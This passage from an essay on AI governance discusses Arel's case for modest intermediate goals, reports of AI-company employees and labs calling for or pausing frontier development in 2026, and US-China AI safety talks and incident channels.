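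Arel is more optimistic and argues that a modest intermediate goal can win support that a grand plan can't. Most people don't want to optimise the distant future, but they do want health, security and better lives, which AI could provide early on. Arel expects them to accept limits on the most dangerous technologies in return. People who are happy with a comfortable life on Earth could keep it forever. Everyone would agree not to leave the solar system, or perhaps the galaxy, until humanity had thought carefully about what to do beyond it. AI companies might help, because their leaders already say they want to benefit everyone.

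The popular parts of this plan aren't the ones that require sacrifice. Voters may like cheap medicine but still reject a ban that delays more of it. Arel's own list of obstacles includes impatience, competition for status, and people who reject the idea of moral progress. Arel also advises advocates not to bring up the deep future with the public, because they don't need to. That could backfire if people later learned they had agreed to something much larger. A commenter on the Forethought bootstrapping essay saw a similar problem with short pauses. People who want fast progress may oppose even a one-month pause if they know its supporters hope to extend it, but hiding that hope would be dishonest.

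Events in 2026 gave Arel's argument some support. In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, had signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". As the blogger Zvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but didn't ask for a slowdown itself. The request was modest enough for people at competing companies to agree on it, although signing it required very little of them.

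Acting on it is harder. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing view in the industry that progress may soon need to slow, but that no lab is in a position to stop alone. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that OpenAI did pause parts of its frontier development after the Hugging Face break-in. Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. OpenAI's pause suggests that a company may stop briefly after an accident has made the danger obvious, but MacAskill's plan needs a whole country to stop before an accident happens.

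The US and China also agreed to new talks on AI safety at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported that former US officials saw the talks as a way to learn about China's progress and weaknesses. In September the two countries agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of advanced AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it wasn't clear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) observed that President Trump was publicly rejecting such guardrails at the same time.

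An incident channel is a much smaller step than a convention on space and digital minds, but bootstrapping is supposed to begin with small steps. Neither country has to give anything up, which is probably why they could agree on it. The think tank IFP recommends that the US use the dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and prepare ways to verify that each side follows them. Verification seems the most useful next step, because MacAskill's convention would admit only countries that could prove they had paused.
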